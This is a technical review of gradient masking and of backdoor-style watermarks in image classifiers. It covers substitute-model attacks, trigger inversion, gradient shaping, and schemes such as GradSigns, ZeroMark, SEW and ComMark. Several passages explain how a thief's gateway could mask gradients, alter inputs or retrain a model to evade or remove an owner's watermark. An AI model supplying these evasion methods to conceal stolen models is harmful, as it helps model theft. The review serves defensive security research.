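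"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" describes an attack that gets past gradient masking by training a substitute model. The attacker sends pictures to the target model, records its labels, and trains the substitute to imitate it. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradients to compute perturbations and tries these on the target. With 800 queries, this fooled a handwritten-digit classifier hosted by Amazon 96% of the time and one hosted by Google 89%. It also worked on networks trained with defensive distillation, which flattens the gradients near the training pictures, although perturbations computed directly on those networks had failed.

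Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, sorted the causes into three groups:

- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long chains of computation. Multiplying many small slopes gives a number too small to use, and multiplying many large ones gives a number too big.
- **Shattered gradients** come from steps such as rounding, which have no useful slope, or from numerical errors.
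- **Randomised gradients** come from defences that alter each query at random, so that one calculation reflects only one random version of the picture.

The attacker can work around each of these. If a rounding step barely changes the picture, the attacker can apply it when computing the model's output and ignore it when computing the gradient. To handle randomness, the attacker can average over many random versions. Rewriting the search in terms of a different variable can avoid the long chain.

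Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on one of these effects, and the new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly. On CIFAR-10, the attacks reduced the accuracy of the four defences that relied on these effects to between 0% and 9%. A network trained on adversarial images, which had usable gradients, was still 47% accurate under an attack of the same strength.

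### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a picture is a single number x between 0 and 1, and a classifier chooses between classes A and B. It gives B the probability:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − 0.5)))

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, and k sets its steepness. The classifier returns B when p is above 0.5, so the boundary is at x = 0.5 whatever the value of k. The slope of the curve is k · p · (1 − p). For a picture at x = 0.45:

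| Steepness k | Probability of B | Slope at 0.45 | Slope at the boundary | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 2.4 | 2.5 | A |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.66 | 25 | A |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 250 | A |

Suppose a search starts at x = 0.45 and has to reach the boundary at x = 0.5. If it moves in proportion to the slope, it makes progress when the curve's steepness, k, is 10 but stays where it is when k is 1,000. The distance is the same in both cases, but the steeper curve is almost flat except near the boundary, so the search never reaches it.

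Someone who sees only labels can find the boundary. If the label is A at 0.45 and B at 0.55, they query the midpoint, keep the half in which the label changes, and repeat. Ten queries locate the boundary to within 0.0001, regardless of the steepness.

The problem also disappears if the search uses the score before it is converted to a probability. That score is k(x − 0.5), so at x = 0.45 its size is 0.05k and its slope is k. Dividing the size by the slope gives the correct distance, 0.05. The same calculation with the gap between the two probabilities gives 0.052 when k is 10, but 2.6 × 10¹⁸ when k is 1,000, although pixel values only run from 0 to 1. An owner who estimates a trigger's radius should therefore use scores rather than probabilities.

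### Why a label-only test isn't affected

Suppose the operator of a stolen copy multiplies all the model's scores by 100 before converting them to probabilities. A margin of 2 becomes 200, the probabilities become practically 100% and 0%, and the gradient of the loss vanishes. But the same class still has the highest score for every picture, so the match rate doesn't change.

No published study seems to show gradient masking alone defeating a label-only test. The attacks by Hitaj and Mancini, for example, replace the model's answer or outvote it. A counterexample is unlikely, because a trigger can lose its label only if a decision boundary moves past it or something alters the input image or the answer.

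Some masking methods change the model's answers as a side effect. A gateway that rounds pixel values or shifts images at random makes gradients harder to use, but it also alters the trigger images. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the first one's answers, and that network may not learn the triggers. If the match rate falls in these cases, the tester should treat a drop caused by altered images as evasion and a drop caused by retraining as removal.

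### The trigger's path through the network

Masking can hide how a trigger produces its label from someone who examines the model from the inside. This is the most sensible meaning of "hiding trigger propagation". A picture passes forward through the network's layers, h₁ to h_n, which turn it into the class scores z. To find out which pixels mattered, an analyst works backwards and multiplies the slopes of all the steps:

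∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂z · ∂z/∂h_n · … · ∂h₂/∂h₁ · ∂h₁/∂x

A saliency map colours each pixel according to the size of its entry in the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image, so a watermark stamp that determines the label should stand out. But the chain rule computes this gradient as a product, and if any factor is zero, the whole gradient is zero and the map is blank. The stamp still affects the forward pass and produces the preset label.

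*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of vote-counting software, describes accidental gradient masking in undefended networks that distinguish filled ovals from empty ones on ballot papers. For one filled oval, the final scores were 49.2 for "filled" and −48.6 for "empty". The probability of "empty" was about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which the computer rounded to zero. The first factor in the gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, here [1, 0] − [1, 0] = [0, 0], so every later product was also zero. A similar oval with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 gave a usable gradient. In one network, all 1,000 clear examples tested had a zero gradient at the first step of the attack.

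Trigger images may have the same problem, because owners often repeat them many times in training, which can make a network extremely confident about them. Nobody seems to have measured this for watermarks. The analyst can take the gradient of the scores instead of the loss, or cover parts of the picture and see when the label changes. If covering one corner changes the label from "cat" back to "dog", that corner affects the label, regardless of the gradients.

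### Trigger inversion

Gradients are much more important to an operator who wants to find a secret stamp and then train the model to ignore it. In trigger inversion, the operator treats the unknown stamp as a quantity to optimise. A mask M specifies which pixels the stamp covers, and a pattern Δ specifies their values. For a candidate label y, the operator looks for the M and Δ that minimise:

Σ loss(y, f((1 − M) · x + M · Δ)) + λ · size(M), summed over a set of ordinary pictures x

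The expression inside f is picture x with the stamp on it. The first term is low when the model gives label y to all the stamped pictures. The second term keeps the stamp small, since otherwise the search could cover every picture with an example of class y. The factor λ balances the two terms. The operator doesn't know the preset label, so they repeat the search for every class. A class that needs an unusually small stamp probably has a hidden trigger.

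Random guessing would almost never find a working stamp. A 4 by 4 colour stamp has 48 values, and if each had to be within 0.1 of the original on a scale from 0 to 1, a random stamp would work with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁴. A gradient search can start far from the right pattern and still find it, provided the gradient points towards it.

Inversion mainly threatens stamps, because a stamp is a single pattern that produces the preset label on many pictures. A hundred abstract images with random labels share no pattern to reconstruct, so inversion should be much less useful against them.

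### How gradient shaping defeats the search

Zhu and colleagues designed gradient shaping, or GRASP, to make inversion fail. The trainer stamps 6% of the training pictures and gives them the preset label, as usual. The trainer then stamps another 0.6% with random noise added to the stamp, but keeps their correct labels, so the model learns to respond only to a nearly exact stamp.

This makes the model's output change faster around the trigger. Suppose a 4 by 4 colour stamp moves a picture by a Euclidean distance of 3. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the stamp's 48 values moves the stamped picture by only about 0.7. The probability of the preset label now has to fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over a distance of 0.7 instead of 3, so the average slope is about four times as steep. Zhu and colleagues prove this more generally for noise below a certain size. Their theorem and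 experiments both depend on an increase in the change rate, so their abstract appears to be mistaken in describing it as reduced.

When a steep slope occupies a small region, an inversion search with large steps can jump over the region, while one with small steps takes much longer and is more likely to settle on some other pattern.

Zhu and colleagues measured how well four inversion methods could distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. The measure is again AUC, with guessing at 50%. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results without and with gradient shaping:

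| Backdoor | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | K-arm | Pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stamp (BadNet) | 80% → 55% | 84% → 56% | 85% → 60% | 92% → 80% |
| Smooth stamp (LSBA) | 67% → 55% | 68% → 56% | 72% → 59% | 81% → 64% |
| Correctly labelled training data (Latent) | 79% → 53% | 77% → 55% | 79% → 60% | 88% → 76% |
| Nearly invisible (IMC) | 68% → 56% | 64% → 55% | 77% → 72% | 80% → 71% |

Neural Cleanse and TABOR did little better than guessing on models trained with gradient shaping. But Pixel still scored 80% on the plain stamp, so the claim that gradient shaping defeats all known gradient-based inversion methods is too strong. It is also unclear how precise these figures are, because the paper describes only two clean and two backdoored models for each dataset and network design, and a single comparison of so few models couldn't produce a figure like 79.9%.

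The effect on removal was larger. When TABOR reconstructed the plain stamp and the researchers trained the CIFAR-10 model to ignore the reconstruction, the real stamp's success rate fell by 97.5 percentage points. With gradient shaping, it fell by 1.5 points. The reconstructed stamps overlapped the real ones by less than 20%, and many also worked fairly well on clean models, so TABOR had apparently found an ordinary weakness of the classifier instead of the planted trigger.

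Zhu and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse with steps as small as a tenth of the usual minimum, and its AUC stayed at around 55%. But smaller steps need a longer search to cover the same distance, so an operator who runs the search for longer might do better.

Gradient shaping goes beyond gradient masking because it moves the decision boundary closer to the trigger, so an owner who uses it to protect a watermark should expect a damaged stamp to fail more often. Tests on altered pictures did not show this consistently. Under the strongest JPEG compression, 42.5% of the shaped triggers worked, compared with 39.2% of the plain ones. Under the strongest brightness change, the figures were 69.2% and 74.6%, and under a medium contrast change they were 33.2% and 16.8%. The comparison used only one model of each kind, so the small differences may be due to chance.

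This is probably because random noise on the stamp resembles none of these alterations, so training the model to reject noisy stamps did little to change its response to compressed or darkened ones. Noise is the main concern, because Zhu and colleagues warn that training with very faint noise can leave the trigger less tolerant of noise than the main task, so that an operator could easily disable the trigger.

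### A signature in the gradients

Some ownership tests do use gradients, and masking can interfere with them directly. *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* (Aramoon, Chen and Qu, 2021) introduces GradSigns, a method in which the model labels ordinary pictures as usual and the owner's mark is a pattern in its gradients.

Before training, the owner draws a signature of N random bits, selects some pixel positions to carry it, chooses a class, and generates a secret table of numbers K between −1 and 1. Let Gᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to carrier pixel i, averaged over pictures from the chosen class. An extra term in the training loss pushes the slopes until, for each bit j:

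Σ Kⱼᵢ · Gᵢ is at least 0 if the bit is 1, and below 0 if the bit is 0

A 64-bit signature cost little on CIFAR-10, where ordinary accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 91.2% for an unmarked model.

To read the signature through an API, the tester needs the probability p that the service gives to the correct class. From this they calculate the loss, J = −log p. They then raise one carrier pixel by a small step h, query again, and estimate:

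Gᵢ ≈ [J(x with pixel i raised by h) − J(x)] / h

The 64-bit CIFAR-10 signature uses 384 carrier pixels and 50 pictures, which takes 50 × 385 = 19,250 queries. Each query looks like an ordinary photograph, so a detector for strange images shouldn't flag it. A gateway that logs queries might still detect the 385 near-identical copies of each picture.

The tester accepts the claim if at least 44 of the 64 bits are correct, which would happen by chance about once in 540 tests. As with random trigger labels, the owner must have committed to the signature in advance.

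Rounding the probabilities masks these slopes. Suppose a step of 0.0001 raises the probability from 0.90000 to 0.90005. A gateway that reports two decimal places returns 0.90 both times, so the estimated slope is zero. With a step of 0.1, the probability might rise to 0.95, a change that is still visible after rounding. Aramoon and colleagues found that longer steps recovered the signature even when the service reported only one decimal place.

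Longer steps also reduce the effect of noise. If random noise typically shifts the loss by 0.01 on each query, the difference between two queries is off by about 0.014. This makes the estimated slope off by about 141 with a step of 0.0001, but only 0.14 with a step of 0.1. But a long step measures the average slope over a wide interval, which may differ from the slope at the picture itself.

In the experiments, the signature remained readable when the gateway added noise to the pictures, unless the noise also badly reduced ordinary accuracy. It also survived random changes to the returned probabilities that kept the top three classes in the right order. Fine-tuning on adversarial pictures, which attacks the gradients more directly, left five of the signature's 64 bits wrong on CIFAR-10 and none on the other two datasets.

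None of these tests used severe masking. An operator who multiplies all the scores by 100 returns a probability of almost exactly 1 for most pictures. The loss is then zero before and after each step, so every estimated slope is zero, and the tester reads every bit of the signature as 1, which is correct for about half the bits by chance. Returning only the predicted label is simpler and makes the loss impossible to calculate. Aramoon and colleagues object that some customers, such as hospitals using a diagnostic model, need exact probabilities. Those services have good reason to return them, but many others could stop without losing customers.

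### Reading the boundary from labels

A tester with label-only access can still estimate a gradient at the decision boundary, where small changes to a picture change its label. *ZeroMark* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this to check whether someone trained a model on a protected dataset. The dataset's owner has stamped some of the pictures in it and given them a preset label. An ordinary test would reveal the stamp to the model's operator, but ZeroMark never sends the stamp.

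The tester starts with ordinary pictures and uses repeated queries to find nearby points on the boundary of the preset class. At each point, they add many small random noise patterns εᵢ and record the labels. With labels alone, the estimate amounts to:

boundary gradient ≈ (1/N) · Σ sᵢ · εᵢ

Here sᵢ is +1 if the service returns the preset label and −1 if it returns another. The average adds the patterns that push the picture into the preset class and subtracts the rest, so it points across the boundary. The tester then calculates the cosine similarity between this direction and the secret stamp. The similarity is 1 if they point the same way and around 0 if they are unrelated.

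In a marked model, adding part of the stamp tends to move an ordinary picture into the preset class with only a small change, so the two directions should be somewhat alike. On CIFAR-10, the highest similarities for a plain stamp averaged 0.10 at the boundary of the preset class and 0.03 at the boundaries of other classes. For a faint overlay covering the whole picture, they averaged 0.37 and 0.03.

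These differences aren't visible in every picture. In one experiment, about 74% of the similarities for the preset class fell within the range for other classes. If the pictures are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 16 has a similarity outside that range.

The paper reports p-values as low as 10⁻⁴⁵ for a plain stamp on CIFAR-10, and at least 0.74 for unmarked models or the wrong stamp. The tiny values overstate the evidence because they come from comparing many pictures within one model. They show that the preset class differs from the others in that model, but not how often an independent model would have a similar difference.

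An owner who chose the stamp at random and committed to it in advance could get a clearer result by comparing it with 999 new random stamps. In an independent model, the real stamp would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. ZeroMark already uses a few random stamps to establish a baseline, so this would be a small extension requiring no extra queries.

Flattened gradients should have no effect on ZeroMark. Multiplying the scores by 100 leaves the boundary in the same place, and the labels on either side still differ. Random noise is more of a problem. If the tester's noise patterns have standard deviation δ, the gateway adds fresh noise of standard deviation σ, and the boundary is roughly flat nearby, the number of queries needed for the same precision rises by a factor of:

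1 + (σ/δ)²

At ZeroMark's default δ of 0.01, gateway noise of 0.05 would require about 26 times as many queries, so a CIFAR-10 test that normally takes nearly 30 minutes would take about 13 hours. Raising δ to 0.05 reduces the factor to 2, but the estimate then covers a wider stretch of the boundary. The noise would also make the operator's model much less accurate, since noise of that strength lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 25 points in the experiment by Qiu and colleagues.

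ZeroMark needs one preset label for all the stamped images, so it can't check for a watermark made of abstract images with random labels. Guo, Li and colleagues also tested whether ZeroMark withstands fine-tuning and pruning, and found that fine-tuning had little effect.

Outsiders can estimate a model's gradients only from its API's answers, so hiding the gradients requires changing or withholding those answers. Some owners of image-to-image and text-to-image models do this with the separate decoder that reads the invisible mark their models add to every picture. An attacker can query the decoder, estimate its gradients, and use them to train a network that erases the mark. *Decoder Gradient Shield* (2025) counters this by slightly altering the decoder's output so that the gradients point the wrong way or have the wrong size. In *Decoder Gradient Shields* (2026), An, Hua and colleagues extend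 the idea to the decoder's input and inner layers, and report that the defence succeeded in every setting they tested. They also note that similar gradient defences for classifiers fail against people who copy a model using only its labels.

### Watermarks that look sturdier than they are

Gradient masking can mislead an owner who uses gradients to test a watermark before release. If a search finds no change smaller than 32/255 that breaks a trigger, the trigger may be robust to changes that small, or the search may have had no gradient to follow because of the masking.

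The ballot study shows how large the error can be. The researchers attacked one network with the usual loss and again with a loss based on the class scores, which avoids the rounding problem. These are the network's accuracies under each attack:

| Largest change to any pixel | Usual loss | Loss based on scores |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 17% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 30% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 65% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 64% | 0% |

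The first column of results should have raised suspicion even without the second. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so a competent attack can't do worse with the higher limit. At 255/255, the attacker can replace the picture entirely, so accuracy should fall to zero. Athalye and colleagues list both patterns as signs of masking. They also recommend checking whether random changes succeed where the gradient search fails, and whether a single large step works better than many small ones.

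Transferred attacks, which are computed on a substitute model, can also reveal gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues trained one network to resist faint perturbations. Stronger perturbations fooled it 10% of the time when computed on the network itself and 39% of the time when computed on a substitute. Attacks using the network's own gradients should have worked at least as well, so those gradients were misleading. When they trained with stronger perturbations, the two rates were 0.9% and 1.3%, which suggests that this network could resist changes of that size. *Fluently Lying* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an object detector. Transferred attacks had almost no effect and direct ones worked, so masking was an unlikely explanation for the detector's unusual behaviour.

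*Keep It Real* (2025) studies defences that compress each image before classifying it. As a control, the researchers replaced one compressor's gradient with random noise and ran the attack again. The results were similar, which suggests that the original gradient was no more useful to the attack than noise, and that the defence seemed strong because of gradient masking.

Researchers now often use AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard set of complementary attacks. Many models that had seemed reliable did much worse against it, according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026). But no single procedure yet covers every kind of system, according to a review of the field in *Auto-ART* (2026). These attacks also look for errors on ordinary pictures, so an owner has to adapt them to look for changes that make trigger images lose their preset labels.

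In a transferred attack, a substitute model trained only on answers to ordinary pictures may never learn the triggers, so its gradients would be of little help in breaking them. The owner can instead train a second marked model on the same trigger set, compute perturbations on it and try them on the first. A label-only search along the decision boundary, like the one in ZeroMark, also works directly on the finished model.

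Even a careful gradient test covers only part of the risk. Blurring, compression and random distortion don't use the model's gradients, so masking offers no protection against them. Good results against one attack also don't prove that a watermark is robust in general. *Neural Network Laundering* describes a removal method that needs no prior knowledge of the watermark's structure and can work with less than 1% of the original amount of training data. The paper reports that every trigger-based watermark it tested was significantly weaker than its designers had claimed.

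## Making triggers harder to dislodge

An owner who expects a hostile gateway can choose sturdier trigger images, label them differently, or change how the model learns them. Most published schemes are designed to resist a thief who modifies the stolen model or trains a new one on its outputs. A watermark that survives those attacks may still fail when a gateway alters the image, so an owner choosing a scheme needs to know which attacks its designers tested.

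### Noise tolerance by type of trigger

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEW*, compared how much noise different triggers can take. They trained models with ten existing watermarks and with their own, added Gaussian noise to the triggers, and adjusted its standard deviation σ by the rule:

σ ← σ + η · average of [p(preset label) − highest p among the other labels]

Here p is the model's probability for a label when it sees the noisy trigger, and η sets the step size. The noise grows as long as the preset label leads on average, and settles where the average lead reaches zero. Qiu and colleagues call this noise level specificity and prefer low values, because a trigger that fails under slight noise is hard to imitate. An owner worried about a gateway can use it as a measure of noise tolerance and prefer high values.

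These are some of the results for a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, where an unmarked model had 93.2% accuracy:

| Trigger | Ordinary accuracy | Noise tolerance (σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract images, random labels | 92.5% | 0.066 |
| Relabelled normal pictures | 92.9% | 0.114 |
| Margin-based | 87.7% | 0.106 |
| Stamped text | 92.9% | 0.351 |
| Entangled stamp | 93.1% | 0.386 |
| Random 6 by 6 stamp | 93.0% | 0.357 |
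| The same stamp with SEW | 92.8% | 0.036 |

On the model with the random stamp, ordinary pictures tolerated noise of 0.067. Abstract images tolerated about as much, which suggests that memorised triggers are not always fragile. Relabelled normal pictures tolerated 1.7 times as much noise as ordinary ones, even though the network has to label each of them differently from similar pictures. An operator who adds noise to every input would therefore tend to give customers wrong answers before these triggers failed.

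The figures for stamps are harder to compare with the others. Qiu and colleagues treat the 6 by 6 stamp as 108 values when they calculate the size of its activation region, which suggests that they added noise only to the stamp. A gateway would add noise to the whole picture.

### Margin-based watermarking

Byungjoo Kim and colleagues' margin-based watermarking (2023) tries to enlarge the trigger effective radius directly. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the owner picks normal pictures, gives them random labels, and pushes them away from the decision boundary during training. This is adversarial training on the triggers. The training program looks for the small change that most weakens each preset label, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the label anyway:

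minimise over the weights: Σ [the highest loss(f(x_k + δ), y_k) for any change δ no larger than ε]

If training succeeds and the search finds the worst change, every trigger has a radius of at least ε. In practice, the search can miss the worst change, especially if the model's gradients are masked.

Pushing the boundary away from a dog labelled "cat" can lower accuracy by causing the model to label other dogs as cats too. Estimates of the loss vary widely. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured a loss of about 2 points and Qiu and colleagues one of 5.4. Xiao, Ye and colleagues, in *Class-feature Watermark*, saw accuracy fall from 93.6% to 73.8%, mainly because the method worked badly with data augmentation, the common practice of training on shifted or flipped copies of each picture. On TinyImageNet, Qiu and colleagues' margin-based model reached only 19.4%, compared with 53.9% for an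 unmarked one. Few owners could accept that loss, so it makes sense to test the method on the intended task before adopting it.

The larger margins also brought no visible gain against random noise. Margin-based triggers tolerated noise of 0.106, slightly less than the 0.114 for relabelled pictures without adversarial training. The training targets computed changes rather than random noise, so this result doesn't mean it failed. But an owner who mainly expects noise would give up about five points of accuracy for protection against computed changes.

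### Entangled watermarks

A network may recognise its triggers by features that it uses for nothing else. Ordinary pictures don't activate those features, so if a thief trains a new model on the stolen model's outputs on ordinary pictures, the new model doesn't inherit the watermark. To prevent this, Hengrui Jia and colleagues' entangled watermarks (2021) add a term to the training loss that mixes the triggers' internal features with those of ordinary pictures.

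Xiao and colleagues measure the degree of mixing as:

entanglement = the lowest value, over all layers, of |w · v| / (‖w‖ ‖v‖)

At each layer of the network, w is the average feature vector of the triggers and v is the average feature vector of ordinary pictures. The layer's value is 1 if w and v point in the same or opposite directions and 0 if they are at right angles. Xiao and colleagues use the lowest value across all layers because they argue that complete separation at any one layer stops the watermark from passing to a new model.

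Entanglement might also help against a gateway. If the model recognises triggers by the same features it uses to classify customers' photographs, an alteration that destroys those features also makes the model worse at classifying the photographs. The evidence is thin. In Qiu and colleagues' noise test, the entangled stamp did only slightly better than stamped text on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but nearly five times as well on TinyImageNet (0.62 compared with 0.13).

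Researchers also disagree on how well entanglement carries triggers over to a stolen copy. When a thief trained a new CIFAR-10 model on the marked model's answers, the new model's match rate was over 99% in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, 41% in Zhu and colleagues' *Reliable Model Watermarking*, and 15% in *T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The baseline match rate for an unmarked model also varied, from 17.5% in Xiao and colleagues' experiments to zero in *T2S*. The owner would have to measure both rates on their own task. Entanglement lowered accuracy by between 0.1 and 2.4 percentage points.

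An operator with the weights and a small sample of ordinary data can also retrain the model to remove an entangled watermark. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues' removal attack reduced the match rate from 99.9% to 8.8% and lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point.

Their proposed replacement gives one shared label to pictures from many classes outside the model's subject. The test then checks whether the model's answers to these pictures still cluster on that label or on a second one they tend to drift to after an attack. On CIFAR-10, 97% of answers still fell on one of these two labels after the same removal attack. For image models that a thief had first copied through queries and then attacked, 65% to 79% did. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.4 points or less, except on Imagenette, where it fell by 2.7. The owner should name the second label before the test, because choosing it afterwards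 gives a model that wasn't stolen extra chances to match. These results concern changes to the model and don't show how the pictures would fare at a gateway.

### How wrong labels weaken the classifier

Most triggers carry deliberately wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues argue that learning these labels leaves shortcuts that outsiders can use to fool the classifier on normal images. They call these attacks "evasion", meaning adversarial perturbations of normal images, not attempts to defeat an ownership test.

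The tests on Imagenette used two attacks. The first looks for one fixed pattern, covering at most 200 pixels, that causes errors on images in general. The second computes a separate change for each image and alters at most 50 pixels, less than 0.1% of the image.

| Watermark | Ordinary accuracy | Fooled by fixed pattern | Fooled by separate changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 2.4% | 32.4% |
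| Entangled stamp | 95.9% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Stamp learned with noisy weights | 97.2% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Mixture of two pictures | 87.9% | 67.1% | 80.1% |
| Margin-based | 89.8% | 12.3% | 38.9% |
| Hard pictures, correct labels | 98.0% | 2.5% | 21.2% |

An ordinary accuracy test would miss most of this damage. The model with the entangled stamp lost only 2.4 points of accuracy, yet one small pattern fooled it on 83% of pictures. Training a network on a stamp means that a few pixels can override everything else in the picture, and an attacker can exploit this without the secret stamp by using another pattern that has a similar effect.

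The case against random labels is weaker. For the margin-based model, Zhu and colleagues supposed that a single hidden pattern δ had caused all the wrong labels, and searched for it:

δ = the pattern that minimises Σ loss(f(x − δ), correct label), summed over the mislabelled pictures

Adding this pattern to new pictures caused far more errors than adding Gaussian noise. But a computed pattern would usually cause more errors than random noise in an unmarked model too, so a fairer comparison would use a pattern computed similarly for that model. The increases in the table are also much smaller for this watermark than for stamps. Zhu and colleagues point out that its adversarial training partly compensates for the damage, and they found that a gap remained when they also trained an unmarked model adversarially. Even so, their conclusion that every scheme based on wrong labels is fundamentally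 flawed goes beyond these tests, which didn't include abstract images.

They also show that a watermark can seem robust because it has ruined part of the classifier. In a deliberately crude scheme, they relabelled ordinary pictures from one CIFAR-100 class as another and trained on them very often. In the extreme case, the model mislabelled the entire class. Any copy trained on its outputs learned the same mistake, so the watermark survived almost perfectly. Overall accuracy fell by only about one point, because each class makes up one hundredth of the data. An owner should check accuracy class by class to detect this damage.

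Two published watermarks survive copying partly because the copies learn from the marked model's answers on training pictures it got wrong. Zhu and colleagues removed every such picture for a marked CIFAR-10 model, then trained copies on its answers to the rest. The match rate on the copies fell from 79% to 53% for the margin-based watermark and from 88% to 30% for the one that mixes two pictures.

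### Hard pictures with correct labels

Zhu and colleagues avoid wrong labels altogether by using realistic pictures that ordinary classifiers get wrong and the marked model has learned to get right. A diffusion model generates each picture in steps, guided by the name of a class c. At each step, the generator also nudges the unfinished picture x in the direction that raises an ordinary classifier's loss:

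x ← x + ξ · ∇loss(f(x), c)

The factor ξ sets the strength of each nudge. The diffusion model keeps the picture recognisable as class c, while the nudges make it hard to classify. Similar adjustments to the starting noise and the finished picture increase the effect.

Correct labels create a problem for the ownership test, because a good independent model might also classify the hard pictures correctly. Zhu and colleagues deal with this by scoring the model on a control set of the same size, made by the same generator:

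score = match rate on the triggers − match rate on the control pictures

An independent model should do about equally well on both sets. Unmarked models scored −1%, 0.2% and 0% on the three datasets, so the correction seems to work. However, the control pictures are ones the marked model still gets wrong. An independent model trained on similar data may share those errors, which would raise its score. An owner could avoid this by randomly dividing one pool of generated pictures into triggers and controls before training.

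The method reduced accuracy only slightly, by 0.3 points on Imagenette, and made the classifier harder to fool than an unmarked one under the attack with separate changes. The owner needs a diffusion model suited to the task. Scores were between 87% and 97% after pruning and fine-tuning, and between 68% and 88% on new models trained on the marked model's answers. Fine-tuning on adversarial images lowered the score more, to 56% on CIFAR-10, but it also lowered the thief's accuracy by about five points.

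The evidence that these triggers can get past a gateway is encouraging but limited. They did well against a filter for unusual pictures. Randomised smoothing, a defence that adds noise, disturbed them much less than it disturbed ordinary adversarial examples. Zhu and colleagues report no tests with blur, compression or relighting.

### Rehearsing what the gateway might do

An owner who can guess how a gateway will alter pictures can make the same alterations during training. Yang and colleagues do this in *ComMark*, which uses light JPEG-style compression as the trigger. In every pass through the data, they apply one of ten operations, such as cropping, blur or added noise, to each picture in a random half of the set. Altered triggers keep the preset label, which widens the activation region in those directions. Altered ordinary pictures keep their correct labels, so the model learns not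 to treat other kinds of processing as the trigger.

Both parts of the training helped. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results without and with the rehearsal:

| Operation | Triggers that still worked | Ordinary pictures given the preset label |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 83% → 99% | 16% → 10% |
| Added noise | 100% → 100% | 30% → 10% |
| JPEG2000 compression | 83% → 95% | 35% → 15% |
| WebP compression | 56% → 89% | 28% → 19% |

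Unaltered triggers worked more than 99% of the time on all four main datasets. Among other operations, WebP on CIFAR-10 set off the watermark most often, at 18.99%, about twice the normal 10%. Lower rates on other datasets can be a bigger problem. On CIFAR-100, JPEG2000 produced the preset label for 9.3% of pictures, about nine times the normal 1%.

Adding the watermark lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.7 points. The choice of trigger creates a more awkward problem, because the model gives the preset label to almost any picture compressed in the right way, and many real pictures are already JPEG-compressed. Shrinking a large photograph after compression probably removes most of the effect. But a customer who sends small pictures that are already the right size and were saved at a similar quality might get the same wrong answer for nearly all of them. The owner should test for this before release.

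Yang and colleagues used the same ten operations for training and for these tests. The results show that a model can learn to tolerate alterations its owner foresaw, but they don't show how it would respond to a new alteration or to one that an attacker computes separately for each picture.

Relighting is a computed change of this kind. The denoising step that Wang and colleagues tried against it ruined the classifier. Rehearsal seems a better approach, because the model would learn what its triggers look like under different lighting and wouldn't have to undo the change. Training on random lighting may not be enough, since the attacker picks an unfavourable lighting for each picture. The owner could use the search from margin-based watermarking to find the permitted lighting that most weakens each preset label, then train on the result. Wang and colleagues' model describes lighting with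 only nine numbers, so this search covers far fewer dimensions than one over 3,072 pixel values. Training this way might therefore distort the decision boundary less and reduce accuracy less, though the owner would have to measure that.

Mei and colleagues rehearse theft instead. Their method, T2S, trains a simulated stolen model on the marked model's answers to ordinary pictures. It then measures the simulated model's loss on the triggers and traces that loss back to the original's weights:

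∂L/∂θ_T = ∂L/∂θ_S · ∂θ_S/∂θ_T

θ_T stands for the weights of the marked model and θ_S for those of the simulated copy. The second factor shows how a small change in the original would change the copy trained from it. The owner can then adjust the original so that future copies are more likely to learn the triggers.

On CIFAR-10, the rehearsal raised the match rate on triggers from 3.7% to 99.9% for new models trained on the marked model's probabilities. When the thief saw only predicted labels, the rate with the rehearsal was 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 68.7% on CIFAR-100. Watermarking lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by half a point, and one pass of the rehearsal took about seven minutes and used 4.9 gigabytes of graphics memory.

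All of Mei and colleagues' robustness tests involve copying or compressing the model. None alters the trigger images, so the 99.9% figure doesn't show that the triggers would survive a blur. Their default trigger is a faint pattern covering the whole picture. An owner who adopts the method should test it against the ordinary alterations in Yang and colleagues' list.

### Specificity against tolerance

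SEW narrows the activation region to make trigger inversion fail, whereas ComMark widens it. Like gradient shaping, SEW gives pictures with noisy stamps their correct labels. Qiu and colleagues train on 100 of these pictures and 100 with the real stamp and the preset label.

The strength of the noise is critical. With its standard deviation fixed at 0.01, the noisy stamps were so similar to the real one that the model gave the preset label to only 53% of the real triggers. At 1.0, they were so different that they barely narrowed the region, and the stamp still tolerated noise of 0.21. SEW therefore adjusts the noise during training to match what ordinary pictures can tolerate, which adds about one second to a training pass of 73 seconds.

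With this method, the random stamp's noise tolerance fell from 0.357 to 0.036. Because the stamp has 108 values, the volume of the region shrinks by the ratio of the two raised to the 108th power:

(0.0364 / 0.3569)¹⁰⁸ ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁷

Three attacks that search for an imitation trigger had previously left match rates of 3% to 8% on CIFAR-10, but they left about 98% against SEW. This is good evidence that the noisy stamps helped, since the two models otherwise had the same kind of trigger and training.

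Specificity doesn't fully explain which watermarks survive, though. An invisible trigger tailored to each picture had almost the same noise tolerance as SEW, 0.037, but one attack reduced its match rate to 4%. The same attack left 89% of the relabelled normal pictures working, although their tolerance was three times as high. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that other features matter, such as using several preset labels.

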